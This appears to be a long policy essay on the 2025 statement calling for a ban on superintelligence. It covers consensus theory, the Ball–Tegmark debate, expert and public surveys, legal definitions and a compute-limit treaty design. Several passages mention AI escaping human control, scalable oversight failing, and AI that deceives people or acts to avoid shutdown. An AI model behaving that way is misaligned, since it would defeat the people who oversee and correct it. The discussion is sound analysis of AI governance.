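Sunstein observes that people who never joined the agreement often have to fill such gaps later. Legislators have created large regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules must be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving officials to work out what that meant. For superintelligence, the work would fall to congressional staff, regulators and company lawyers. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007), he says that agreement on abstract phrases is crucial to making a constitution, while agreement on particular practices is crucial to living under one. Vague wording is therefore more useful for establishing a norm than for enforcing it.

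In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) had already recommended such agreements for AI policy. They wanted researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to cooperate with those who worry about far more powerful future systems. They think the method suits cases where a dispute is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. They also warned of its risks. The parties may not know where their agreement stops, so it can break down without warning. Settling early on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led everyone to a better one. Worst of all, a sloppy agreement may settle on a principle so broad that no action follows from it, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". The 2025 statement is much firmer than that, because a government that allowed superintelligence tomorrow would plainly be defying it. But it is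 far less concrete than the kind of policy Stix and Maas recommend, such as their example of a certification scheme with named safety tests.

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, offers a test of how long such an agreement could last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains that in an overlapping consensus, citizens support the same basic laws, each for reasons within their own worldview. Its example is the Second Vatican Council, which endorsed religious freedom on the Catholic ground that every person has a dignity known through revelation and reason. An atheist can defend the same freedom without appealing to revelation. Sunstein notes that Rawls is chiefly interested in people who agree on abstractions but disagree about particulars, whereas Sunstein studies the reverse.

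*The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) contrasts such a consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while it lacks the power to do better. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century sometimes tolerated each other, but both believed that a ruler ought to suppress heresy, so toleration would have ended as soon as either side won. An agreement is an overlapping consensus only if each party would still keep to it after becoming dominant.

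Rawls had the basic institutions of a democracy in mind, but his test is still useful for a single policy on AI. Moore would keep the prohibition if his side came to power. So would Bengio, as long as nobody knew how to control a superintelligence. The ban itself therefore looks like more than a truce between them. Their agreement on when to end it looks weaker, because Moore would have no reason to lift the ban once the conditions were met if his side were in power. Some of the security officials might fail the test by dropping the ban before the conditions were met. An official who objects only to losing control might find a superintelligence that the Pentagon could control very attractive, whatever the public thought.

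Rawls calls an agreement on principles "worthless" unless people also agree on how to assess the evidence, because otherwise they cannot tell whether anyone has satisfied the principles. He would have citizens rely on common sense and uncontroversial science. His warning applies to all the signatories, who have made scientific consensus a condition without a shared rule for recognising one, in a field where the science is very controversial.

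### Why publish a list at all?

The institute's stated aim is to create common knowledge, which requires much less agreement than passing a law. Suppose three senators, Ann, Ben and Cara, each privately favour a ban on superintelligence. None will speak up without expecting the other two to do the same, because a senator who speaks alone will look like a crank.

1. **Each thinks she or he is alone.** Nobody speaks.
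2. **A pollster visits each senator in private and reveals that the other two agree.** Now everyone knows that all three favour a ban. But Ann doesn't know that Ben has had the same visit. For all she knows, Ben still thinks he is alone and will keep quiet, so she keeps quiet too. Ben and Cara reason the same way, and still nobody speaks.
3. **A newspaper prints all three names on its front page.** Ann knows that Ben has seen the page, and that Ben knows she has seen it. Each can now expect the others to speak, so speaking is no longer a lonely risk.

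Between the second step and the third, each senator learns more about what the other two know, but nothing more about what they want. Even then, the senators may stay silent out of habit, so common knowledge makes speaking up easier but doesn't guarantee it.

This helps explain why an institute that wanted common knowledge might welcome celebrities. Ann can be fairly sure Ben has heard that Prince Harry signed, but she wouldn't know whether he had seen a list of professors on an obscure website.

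People sign texts they would have written differently because, if everyone held out for their own wording, there would be hundreds of statements with one signature each. Nate Soares, a co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was one of these signatories. According to Mowshowitz, he signed to avoid "the narcissism of small differences".

But a list of names can also mislead readers into thinking that the signatories share a reason or would support the same law. The list shows only that they all object to building superintelligence now.

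### The argument over "until"

On the day the statement appeared, Ball called it silly and counterproductive, and said that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He argued that somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible unless the whole world coordinated to prevent it, and that such coordination would create a global body with essentially unchecked power, which might be worse. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the White House, endorsed this criticism and called the text a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz replied that there were other choices, and that people could publicly oppose a race without endorsing a world government.

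Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and popular blogger, defended stating a goal without a plan for reaching it. As Mowshowitz summarises the argument, a vague statement of values lets people discover that many others care, and they can work out specific plans afterwards. Alexander also asked why even the clumsy policy Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing.

In his answer, Ball accepted, a little grudgingly, a comparison with the campaign to abolish slavery, and said he "would have remained silent" if the statement had been "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to the "until proven safe" clause. This surprised Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, who had thought the drafters included it as a concession to make the text more appealing to people like Ball. "I guess they were wrong," he wrote. Mowshowitz suspects that Ball misjudged himself and would have objected to a flat "never"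 too, in different words.

Ball's position is less odd than it sounds. A permanent ban can work as a moral declaration, but a ban "until" certain conditions are met needs someone to judge whether they have been met. In the debate he explained that scientists cannot establish whether a superintelligence is safe by speculation alone, and must build at least large parts of it. If the law forbids that, only a specially approved group may do the research, and that group then has a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. This should most alarm those who signed because they feared concentrated power. Still, either ban would need inspectors with considerable powers to make sure that nobody cheated, and the "until" clause adds a judge of safety to them. Ball also overstated the standard, since the signatories ask for a broad consensus among scientists, not proof.

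A flat "never" would also have lost the institute some of its most valuable supporters. Bengio wants to advance towards superintelligence safely, and Tegmark himself told Ball that doing it safely in twenty years would be much better than sprinting there in three. Moore gives up nothing by signing, because the clause never obliges him to accept superintelligence. The concession was worth making for this coalition, even though it did not persuade the critic it might have won over.

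Tegmark told Ball that the statement's wording was vague on purpose, because public opposition creates the political will that brings experts together to write a law. He compared this to child labour, arguing that people rightly demanded a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", and the legal details came later. Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice, and that he and Tegmark disagree about what intelligence and superintelligence are.

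Mowshowitz doubts that the first reply is relevant, because the principle is the same however hard the work is. The second reply weakens the analogy more. Campaigners against child labour could point to a seven-year-old in a cotton mill and argue about fifteen-year-olds later. Nobody can point to a superintelligence, so opponents and supporters may be picturing different things, as Ball and Tegmark evidently were. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01 per cent, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 per cent if AI has no equivalent of the FDA.

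Ball had met the same difficulty when he helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. He told Tegmark that the plan, which had many authors, never mentions superintelligence partly because they could not be sure they all meant the same thing by the word.

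## What would count as scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe?

The signatories want the prohibition to last at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety, but they don't explain how to recognise it. A legislature that wrote this condition into law would have to decide whose opinions count, how many scientists must agree, what claim they must agree on and who declares that consensus has been reached.

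### What the condition leaves open

Whether there is a consensus could depend entirely on which scientists are asked. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and asked whether they agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 1.29, people in industry 2.71 and academics 2.93. The survey included very few safety researchers, probably seven, since every average Field gives for them is a multiple of one-seventh. Still, the gap between them and the other two groups is large.

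Field noticed that the least worried experts also knew least about the theory of AI safety. About 63 per cent of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain such concepts better. But the pattern could also arise because people who already fear advanced AI have more reason to study its dangers. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which covered 59 people in February 2026, pointed out that those who think advanced AI is far off seldom become leaders in AI safety. A vote among safety specialists would be well informed but self-selected, and a vote of the whole field would include many people who had never studied the question.

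Requiring agreement from two-thirds or nine-tenths of scientists would not help much without a definition of "safely". If every AI scientist put the chance that a certain project would end in catastrophe at 5 per cent, they would still disagree about whether it was safe. Tegmark often cites nuclear reactors, whose builders, he says, must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Engineers can do that calculation, but lawmakers or regulators choose the limit. The consensus condition sets no such limit, so scientists would have to judge what risk is acceptable, which their training gives them no special authority to do.

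Because the text has "will be done" and not "can be done", scientists would also have to predict how managers, spies and governments behave.

The hardest question is what role researchers at AI companies should have. They know the newest systems best, often months before outsiders see them, but their pay depends on their employers continuing the work. Tegmark would exclude them because he wants reviewers who have no money at stake, but that would also remove some well-informed critics. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quoted two employees of leading companies who supported such a ban. One works on safety at OpenAI, and the other, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, considered an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Courts let interested parties give evidence but not vote, and the same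 rule could work here.

### Three ways to find a consensus

The best-known method for establishing scientific consensus is the one used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies set up in 1988. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, who assess the published research and use agreed terms for how certain their conclusions are. "Very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90 per cent. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line. This takes time. The panel found a "discernible" human influence on the climate in 1995 but did not call that influence "unequivocal" until 2021.

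AI already has a rough equivalent. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, brings together about a hundred experts under Yoshua Bengio. They summarise the evidence and record their disagreements, but they don't recommend policies. To judge whether the consensus condition had been met, they would need a mandate to answer that question directly. Unlike climate scientists, who can all measure the same atmosphere, they would also need access to companies' unpublished results. They might need another chair too, because Bengio signed the statement and its opponents would distrust even a correct finding that superintelligence was still unsafe.

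A survey would be quicker and reach far more researchers. It would need a list of eligible voters, a fixed question and a good response rate. Field wrote to 1,090 people and heard from about a tenth of them. If a ban on such a valuable technology depended on a poll like this, a few hundred motivated people could change the result. Most voters would also be relying on a general impression, since they could not have examined the system.

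Drug approval, the model Tegmark prefers, deals with one product at a time. It fits the words "will be done" best because reviewers could examine what a particular company intends to do. It would require an agency with enough skilled staff, agreed tests and the power to refuse approval. But a regulator's decision isn't a scientific consensus. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, although none of the eleven outside experts who voted had accepted its main trial as primary evidence that it worked.

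A workable version of the condition would probably need both a panel and a regulator. The panel could judge whether anybody knows how to control a superintelligence, and the regulator would consider applications only after the panel had concluded that somebody does. Surveys could then show whether researchers in the field agreed with the panel.

### Where AI researchers stand

No panel has answered that question, so surveys are the best evidence of what researchers think. The surveys differ in their respondents and questions.

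The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. The survey received 475 responses, 67 per cent from academics and 19 per cent from corporate researchers (AAAI, 2025). RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports on a question close to the statement's proposal. The question was about halting research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, until people can fully control such systems.

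The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) is more recent, but its respondents work in national security and most of them probably don't do AI research. Their views matter if "scientific consensus" is supposed to cover sabotage, theft and war.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field, 2025 | 111 AI experts, about two-thirds academics | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |
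| Field, 2025 | Same | Are catastrophic risks from advanced AI generally overstated? | 43% agreed |
| Field, 2025 | Same | Can we always turn off AIs that behave badly? | 35% agreed |
| RTInsights, apparently on AAAI, 2025 | 475 members of the AI research community | Should AGI research halt until full control is possible? | A minority said yes; most opposed a halt or thought it unenforceable |
| Institute for Security and Technology, 2026 | National security practitioners | When will AI operate beyond human control, with no way to regain it? | 33% expected this within ten years |
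| Institute for Security and Technology, 2026 | Same | How likely is an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 2050? | 40% said at least 5% |

Field also asked when people should build AGI, offering answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", while about 36 per cent of the industry respondents preferred rapid development. Field found little agreement within or between the groups.

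Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) describes a much larger University College London survey of 4,260 researchers, but its fieldwork dates from summer 2024, before the first reasoning models. Older surveys are out of date. In the best known, which AI Impacts ran in 2023, roughly 40 per cent of respondents saw more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes, according to Field.

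The consensus condition is plainly unmet on these figures. But they don't support Tegmark's stronger claim, in his debate with Dean Ball, that there is a broad scientific consensus that the problem of controlling such systems remains unsolved. A third of Field's respondents thought people could always switch off a badly behaved AI, so they presumably saw little to solve. The prohibition doesn't depend on Tegmark's claim, because it stays as long as scientists disagree.

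In early 2025, 42 per cent of Field's respondents agreed that AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists, was too far away to worry about. Fewer would probably agree now, because AI solved several famous problems in mathematics in the autumn of 2026.

### Can a law define superintelligence?

In his debate with Tegmark on Shapira's podcast, Ball argued that no law could define superintelligence without also covering useful systems. He reasoned that the aviation and medical rules Tegmark admires bind companies because they are law, and a law has to specify what it covers. He feared, for example, that lawmakers would ban a hypothetical GPT-7 because it looked frightening.

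Whether a ban would catch GPT-7 depends on a few words, and the institute's own two definitions differ.

| Text | Wording | Would it cover Ball's GPT-7? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement's preamble, Future of Life Institute | Significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks" | No, if people still run companies or win elections better |
| Press release, Hardin | Outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks" | Possibly, depending on how one counts tasks |
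| Sanders–Casar bill, official summary | Matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" | Almost certainly |

"Most" is also much harder to apply. An inspector can show that a system has *not* passed the "essentially all" mark by finding one large area in which some people are still clearly better, but would need a complete list of cognitive tasks to decide whether it has passed the "most" mark. Proving theorems could count as one task or as sixty, one for each branch of mathematics, and that choice might determine whether a system was legal.

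The third row comes from an actual bill. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced legislation in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence permanently. The bill therefore has no consensus condition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes systems that only match human performance, as well as any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators could go to prison for up to twenty years.

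Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill would also outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits. One of these is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors had already said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their description, the bill would make existing systems illegal. Reason is a libertarian magazine that dislikes most regulation, but this argument needs only the sponsors' words. The sponsors may not mind, since they also want to pause the development of advanced AI. For Ball, though, the bill is a nearly perfect example of lawmakers trying to define the danger and covering much else.

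### Has Ball's harmless system arrived?

The mathematical abilities that Ball expected by about 2030 came much sooner. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Dan Kagan-Kans, November 2026) covers how physicists received the proof. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open question in mathematics. The same month OpenAI proved how fast anyone can multiply very large matrices. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) explains the result.

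AI has not, in Ball's phrase, "largely solved mathematics". Yam News reported in late November that several Millennium Prize problems were still open, including P versus NP, which asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. The proofs also don't show whether the same models can out-argue the best lawyers. But Ball's example no longer sounds like science fiction, and part of his prediction has held up, since these systems have made discoveries that mathematicians had sought for decades and none of them has overthrown a government. A ban that covered these systems would have blocked valuable work.

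Events that same autumn also weakened Ball's case. He had listed faster AI research among the benefits of his system. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. A system can be harmless and still shorten the time until its makers build a dangerous one. Ball wanted safety standards to develop from experience over a decade or more. If capable systems arrive years earlier than expected and then help build their successors, there will be less experience to learn from.

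### Tegmark's answer, and Ball's reply

Tegmark's licensing scheme avoids the problem of definition. If credible experts thought a system might do harm, its maker would have to show an "FDA for AI" that the system would not, for example, teach terrorists to make biological weapons or escape human control. The company would choose its own methods and quantify the benefits and harms. Tegmark thought this would make safety research profitable, because the first company to meet the standard would win the market. He estimated that leading AI companies spend about 1 per cent of their budgets on safety, far less than drug makers spend on trials and safety.

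Ball answered that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as the composition of a turbine blade, rather than proof that the plane won't crash. He did not see what the equivalent statements would be for a system that can do almost anything. He also expected threatened industries and workers to turn the regulator against useful systems, and he warned that regulators write the assumptions of their time into law. He thought the FDA still tests drugs on large groups because its founders believed a disease was much the same in every patient, and that this now holds back treatments made for one person.

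Ball preferred to regulate the points where AI touches the physical world. In the White House he had worked on rules that require companies selling synthetic DNA to screen orders for parts of dangerous viruses. For most other harms he favored lawsuits, followed by standards based on experience, as happened with cars and seat belts. Tegmark objected that this works only when society can survive its mistakes, which is why people aren't allowed to buy hydrogen bombs even if they promise to be careful. If everyone were dead, he argued, there would be nobody left to compensate. Ball conceded that lawsuits don't help in that case and that extreme risks are a classic reason for making rules in advance, but he thought this particular risk was tiny.

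Both men were partly right about definitions. Licensing avoids the need to define superintelligence, but it still needs a rule for which systems require a licence, and lawyers would find much to dispute in "plausible experts think it could cause harm". Ball said that a company had been able to sell genetically engineered mouth bacteria without consulting the FDA because the law classed them as a probiotic. His objection therefore still applies to licensing, but less strongly. A licensing law will cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones, as most laws do, and the harmless ones will usually only be delayed. The objection is much stronger against a flat prohibition with prison terms, like the Sanders–Casar bill.

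### Can anyone show that a system is safe before building it?

Ball's objection is harder to answer. He argues that researchers must build much of a system to learn whether it is safe, and that a ban on development would forbid this.

Simeon, one of Ball's critics in the online exchange that Mowshowitz collected, thought it was possible to prove a superintelligence safe before building it. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could ever prove this, and wanted the risk reduced to an acceptable level. Tegmark offered a calculation he had done with three MIT students on scalable oversight, a plan in which people use weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. They found that it failed 92 per cent of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. They didn't need to build a superintelligence to do this, so some research can come first. But the result depends on the model's assumptions, and a calculation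 that showed 99 per cent success would reassure very few people.

Tegmark's example of nuclear reactors fits superintelligence much better than his comparison with medicines. Companies test a drug after making it, but a superintelligence might escape during testing. With a reactor, by his account, the company must calculate the risk of a meltdown before it starts building. Engineers can do this because they understand the physics, but no comparable theory of AI exists.

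Ball is right that the condition is circular if it demands complete knowledge of a superintelligence before anyone builds one, but not if scientists may learn from weaker systems. They could require a method of control to work on one generation of models, predict how well it will work on a slightly stronger generation, and confirm that prediction before anyone builds a more powerful one. Some uncertainty would remain at every step, and a law would need to set how much is acceptable.

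### Who would be allowed to build it?

Ball warned about a monopoly because he feared tyranny, which worried him more than defeat by China. He pictured a small ruling group that controls the decisive weapon, a middle class that lives off legal privileges, and a large underclass with little power over their own lives. He thought licensing would make this outcome more likely.

Some American lawmakers have already considered state control. A Senate bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI systems, and its options for preventing or managing superintelligence include nationalisation. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a reviewer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, welcomed this as a sign that the sponsors took the danger seriously. Ball would presumably see it as confirming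 his fears.

But a monopoly isn't inevitable. Many companies hold FDA approvals, and under Tegmark's scheme any company that met the standard could have a licence. Axios' *First look* (2026) previewed a different plan, in which the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and several companies in several countries develop AI gradually over perhaps a decade. That plan depends on Chinese cooperation, which Ball doubted. Tegmark was more hopeful, because he thought the Chinese Communist Party would never let a company build something that might overthrow it. He based this largely on Elon Musk's account of a conversation with Chinese officials. Ball's warning is therefore stronger against a total ban with one exempt laboratory than against licences that many companies can win.

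### What an enforceable ban would involve

The same institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe in full how the prohibition in the 2025 statement could work in practice. Under their design, the United States and China would lead a coalition of as many countries as possible. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

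They avoid the problem of definition by limiting computing power, which inspectors can measure. The unit is the FLOP, a single elementary calculation.

- **More than 10²⁴ FLOP.** Nobody may train a model on this scale.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.** Developers need approval, and the coalition monitors the training.
- **Less than 10²² FLOP.** Developers need no permission.

The limit is low enough that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, exceeded it fourfold, taking about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Scher and colleagues accept that this would rule out useful systems, because no one knows how much computing power makes a model dangerous and they would rather set the limit too low than too high.

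To enforce the ceiling, the coalition would track AI chips from the factory onwards and search for those already sold. It would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, which are powerful Nvidia chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would impose sanctions on countries that broke the rules and, if those failed, disrupt their projects by other means.

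Controlling chips isn't enough, because programmers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed falls to a third each year. Over four years it falls by a factor of 81, so a model that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP needs only about 10²². They would therefore also ban some research on AI methods. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

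This would give governments considerable power over researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger of authoritarian abuse but consider the alternative worse, since at present a private company might build a superintelligence controlled by between one and ten people. The conditions they suggest for lifting the ban make the consensus requirement more concrete. Researchers would need a multi-year record of solving problems in controlling AI, and an established consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build the system. That project closely resembles the approved group Ball warned about. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement, so those two governments would probably decide when scientists had agreed.

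Part of the design may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues concentrate on stopping new training, but they warn that once somebody has trained a model that can do much of the work of AI research, governments will also have to control how people run existing models, which will require more invasive measures. If METR's estimate is right, the companies may already be using such models internally.

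## What would count as strong public buy-in?

People have bought in to a plan when they accept it and will help make it work. Buy-in is more than not objecting, so the condition seems to require the public to want superintelligence before anyone builds it. The signatories don't say which public they mean, how to measure what it wants, or how much support would count as "strong".

In the Future of Life Institute's press release, Hardin wrote that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in and cited a new poll. The pollsters had grouped American adults by how they thought companies should develop "superhuman AI". People counted as bought in only if they would leave development to normal business processes or wanted it as quickly as possible. The "not bought in" group included those who would allow it once someone had confirmed that it was safe, as well as those who would never allow it.

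These categories describe opinion in 2025 fairly well, but they cannot be used to decide when to lift the prohibition. If scientists came to agree that a particular superintelligence would be safe, people who had been waiting for that agreement would presumably be in favour, but they would still count as opponents under the old question. A useful question would have to be asked later, describe a real proposal and the evidence for its safety, and ask whether to go ahead.

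### Three American surveys

Three surveys come closest to testing public support for the statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the full results of the poll released with it. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute polled voters again, this time on principles for a broader declaration about AI, one of which nearly repeats the statement. Its *AI Principles* (2026) gives the questions and answers. The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that studies opinion on AI, ran its own survey that June and published the results in *AI Toplines* (2026). Some of its questions were forced choices between two stated policies, though respondents could also answer "not sure".

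| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults, ±2.2 points | How should companies develop superhuman AI? (asked after a description and a list of benefits and risks) | 30% never; 34% only once someone confirms it is controllable and safe; 16% ambiguous; 16% bought in |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 likely voters, ±4.7 points | Agree or disagree: prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it "can be done safely and controllably, with strong public support" | 69% agree; 9% disagree; 24% not sure |
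| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters, ±4.2 points | Agree or disagree: before building smarter-than-human AI, developers must show that they can control it | 82% agree; 8% disagree |
| Same | Same | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on AI more powerful than today's? | 66% standards; 21% ban |
| Same | Same | A ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation? | 63% ban; 17% no regulation |

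The February question replaces the statement's "will be done" with the weaker "can be done", and "buy-in" with "support". It also came under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge", after several pairs of statements contrasting human control with speed. Even so, 24 per cent were not sure, more than for any of the neighbouring questions about off-switches and human authority, and only 45 per cent agreed strongly. Most voters seem to like the statement when they read it, but many have no firm opinion about superintelligence.

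When the statement came out, Max Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure comes from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which found that only 5 per cent wanted development "as quickly as possible". Tegmark counted everyone else as an opponent of the race. But 16 per cent favoured developing superhuman AI, including about 11 per cent who would have left it to normal business processes, which produced the race. Another 16 per cent were ambiguous and about 4 per cent fitted none of the groups, which leaves 64 per cent as the figure he could have defended.

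The press release also overstates what that number shows. It says that 64 per cent opposed superintelligence until there is "scientific agreement" on safety. As Transformer reported, almost half of them had said "never". The others wanted confirmation of safety without saying who should give it.

Bryson Gillette's respondents also approved of policies that are hard to reconcile. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause. Yet one of the three most popular approaches was to regulate advanced AI "like software", which governments mostly leave alone. Respondents could support as many approaches as they liked, and it is easy to agree with a reasonable-sounding sentence.

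Of the people who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72 per cent were not bought in to superhuman AI, against 49 per cent of those who scored lowest. The gap may help the signatories, because it suggests that opposition is more than ignorance. However, the quiz gave points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so it partly measured whether respondents had heard about the dangers. By contrast, people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more enthusiastic than average.

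### Do Americans want a ban or strict rules?

In the June survey, 82 per cent wanted companies to hold off until they could demonstrate control, but 66 per cent preferred standards to a ban. Those shares add up to 148 per cent, so at least 48 per cent of the voters gave both answers.

Voters who opposed superintelligence could still sensibly choose the standards over the ban. The standards would have required companies to build in guardrails that stop AI from "evading human control", and a voter could reasonably think that this already forbids an uncontrollable superintelligence. The ban would have made it illegal to build anything more powerful than existing systems until research proved it safe. That includes next year's slightly better chatbot, so anyone who wanted the chatbot but not superintelligence had good reason to choose the standards.

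The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets support for the ban as mostly a refusal to leave AI unregulated. A parallel set of questions supports this interpretation. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI rules, 57 per cent wanted to ban data centres from their area, but only 38 per cent did when the alternative was a data centre with guardrails. The institute writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the wording of these forced choices doesn't match that description. The standards option lists the disasters it would prevent and mentions no costs, which probably made it more appealing.

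None of these surveys asked people to choose between standards and the statement's policy, a ban on superintelligence alone. If they had, support for the ban would probably have fallen between 21 per cent and 69 per cent, because nearly everyone who would ban all stronger AI would presumably ban superintelligence too, and some of the 69 per cent would switch to standards. That range is very wide, given that the policy's backers say the public supports it.

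That matters little for the buy-in condition, however, which depends on whether people want superintelligence built, and few do. In surveys by Blue Rose Research (2026), only 17 per cent expected AI that became more intelligent than humans to be mostly beneficial. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58 per cent of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61 per cent expected humans to keep little or no control of it. Bryson Gillette also ran that survey, in September 2026. The 58 per cent is not directly comparable with the 64 per cent of the year before because both the question and the sample had changed.

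Pollsters without a stake in the statement have mostly asked about AI in general. They found a worried public that wants AI to go slower:

- **February 2026.** The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put that group at 63 per cent, with 19 per cent content with the pace and 2 per cent wanting it faster.
- **February and March.** The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults, of whom 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.
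- **September.** CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
- **September.** In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards.
- **October.** Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covered an AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten also wanted AI kept under human control.

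The CBS result matches the AI Policy Institute's finding that people prefer restraint to a halt. A survey by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, suggests the opposite. According to Common Dreams, more than two-thirds of over 1,300 likely voters backed the Sanders–Casar proposal. The proposal combines a ban with safety rules, so voters who wanted either had a reason to support it.

### Which public?

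Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained in the press release that no AI developer had been "asking humanity if this is OK", and said that the institute had asked. But it had asked only Americans, who make up about 4 per cent of the world's population.

Some evidence comes from Britain, where YouGov carried out two polls for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) found that 60 per cent thought public policy should prevent superintelligent AI from emerging. *2025 Poll Results* (2025) found that 73 per cent favoured halting its quick development, but this figure is hard to interpret because someone could reject quick development and accept slow development. In a survey from the Center for Data Innovation (2024), only 21 per cent of British adults thought that trying to create a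 superintelligence was a good idea, and 40 per cent hadn't known that leading laboratories were trying. This survey is more persuasive because its sponsor, a think tank generally friendly to the technology industry, had no wish for this result. The independent research institute NatCen found 72 per cent support for laws on AI, but its survey concerned uses such as facial recognition and welfare decisions.

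People in Britain and the United States are rather gloomy about AI, and a worldwide poll might not look like an American one. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of people in China thought AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The question wasn't about superintelligence, though, which the Chinese respondents might fear as much as anyone.

It matters a great deal which public has to agree. If each country applies the condition to its own citizens, one enthusiastic country could build a superintelligence that everybody else has to live with. If every country has to approve, each has a veto and the prohibition is close to permanent. Requiring a worldwide majority would avoid both problems, but no existing institution could count one. Americans disagree about how much to involve other countries. Fox News (2026) found that about six in ten Democrats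 wanted to coordinate with them on AI, while about six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently.

### How could anyone measure it?

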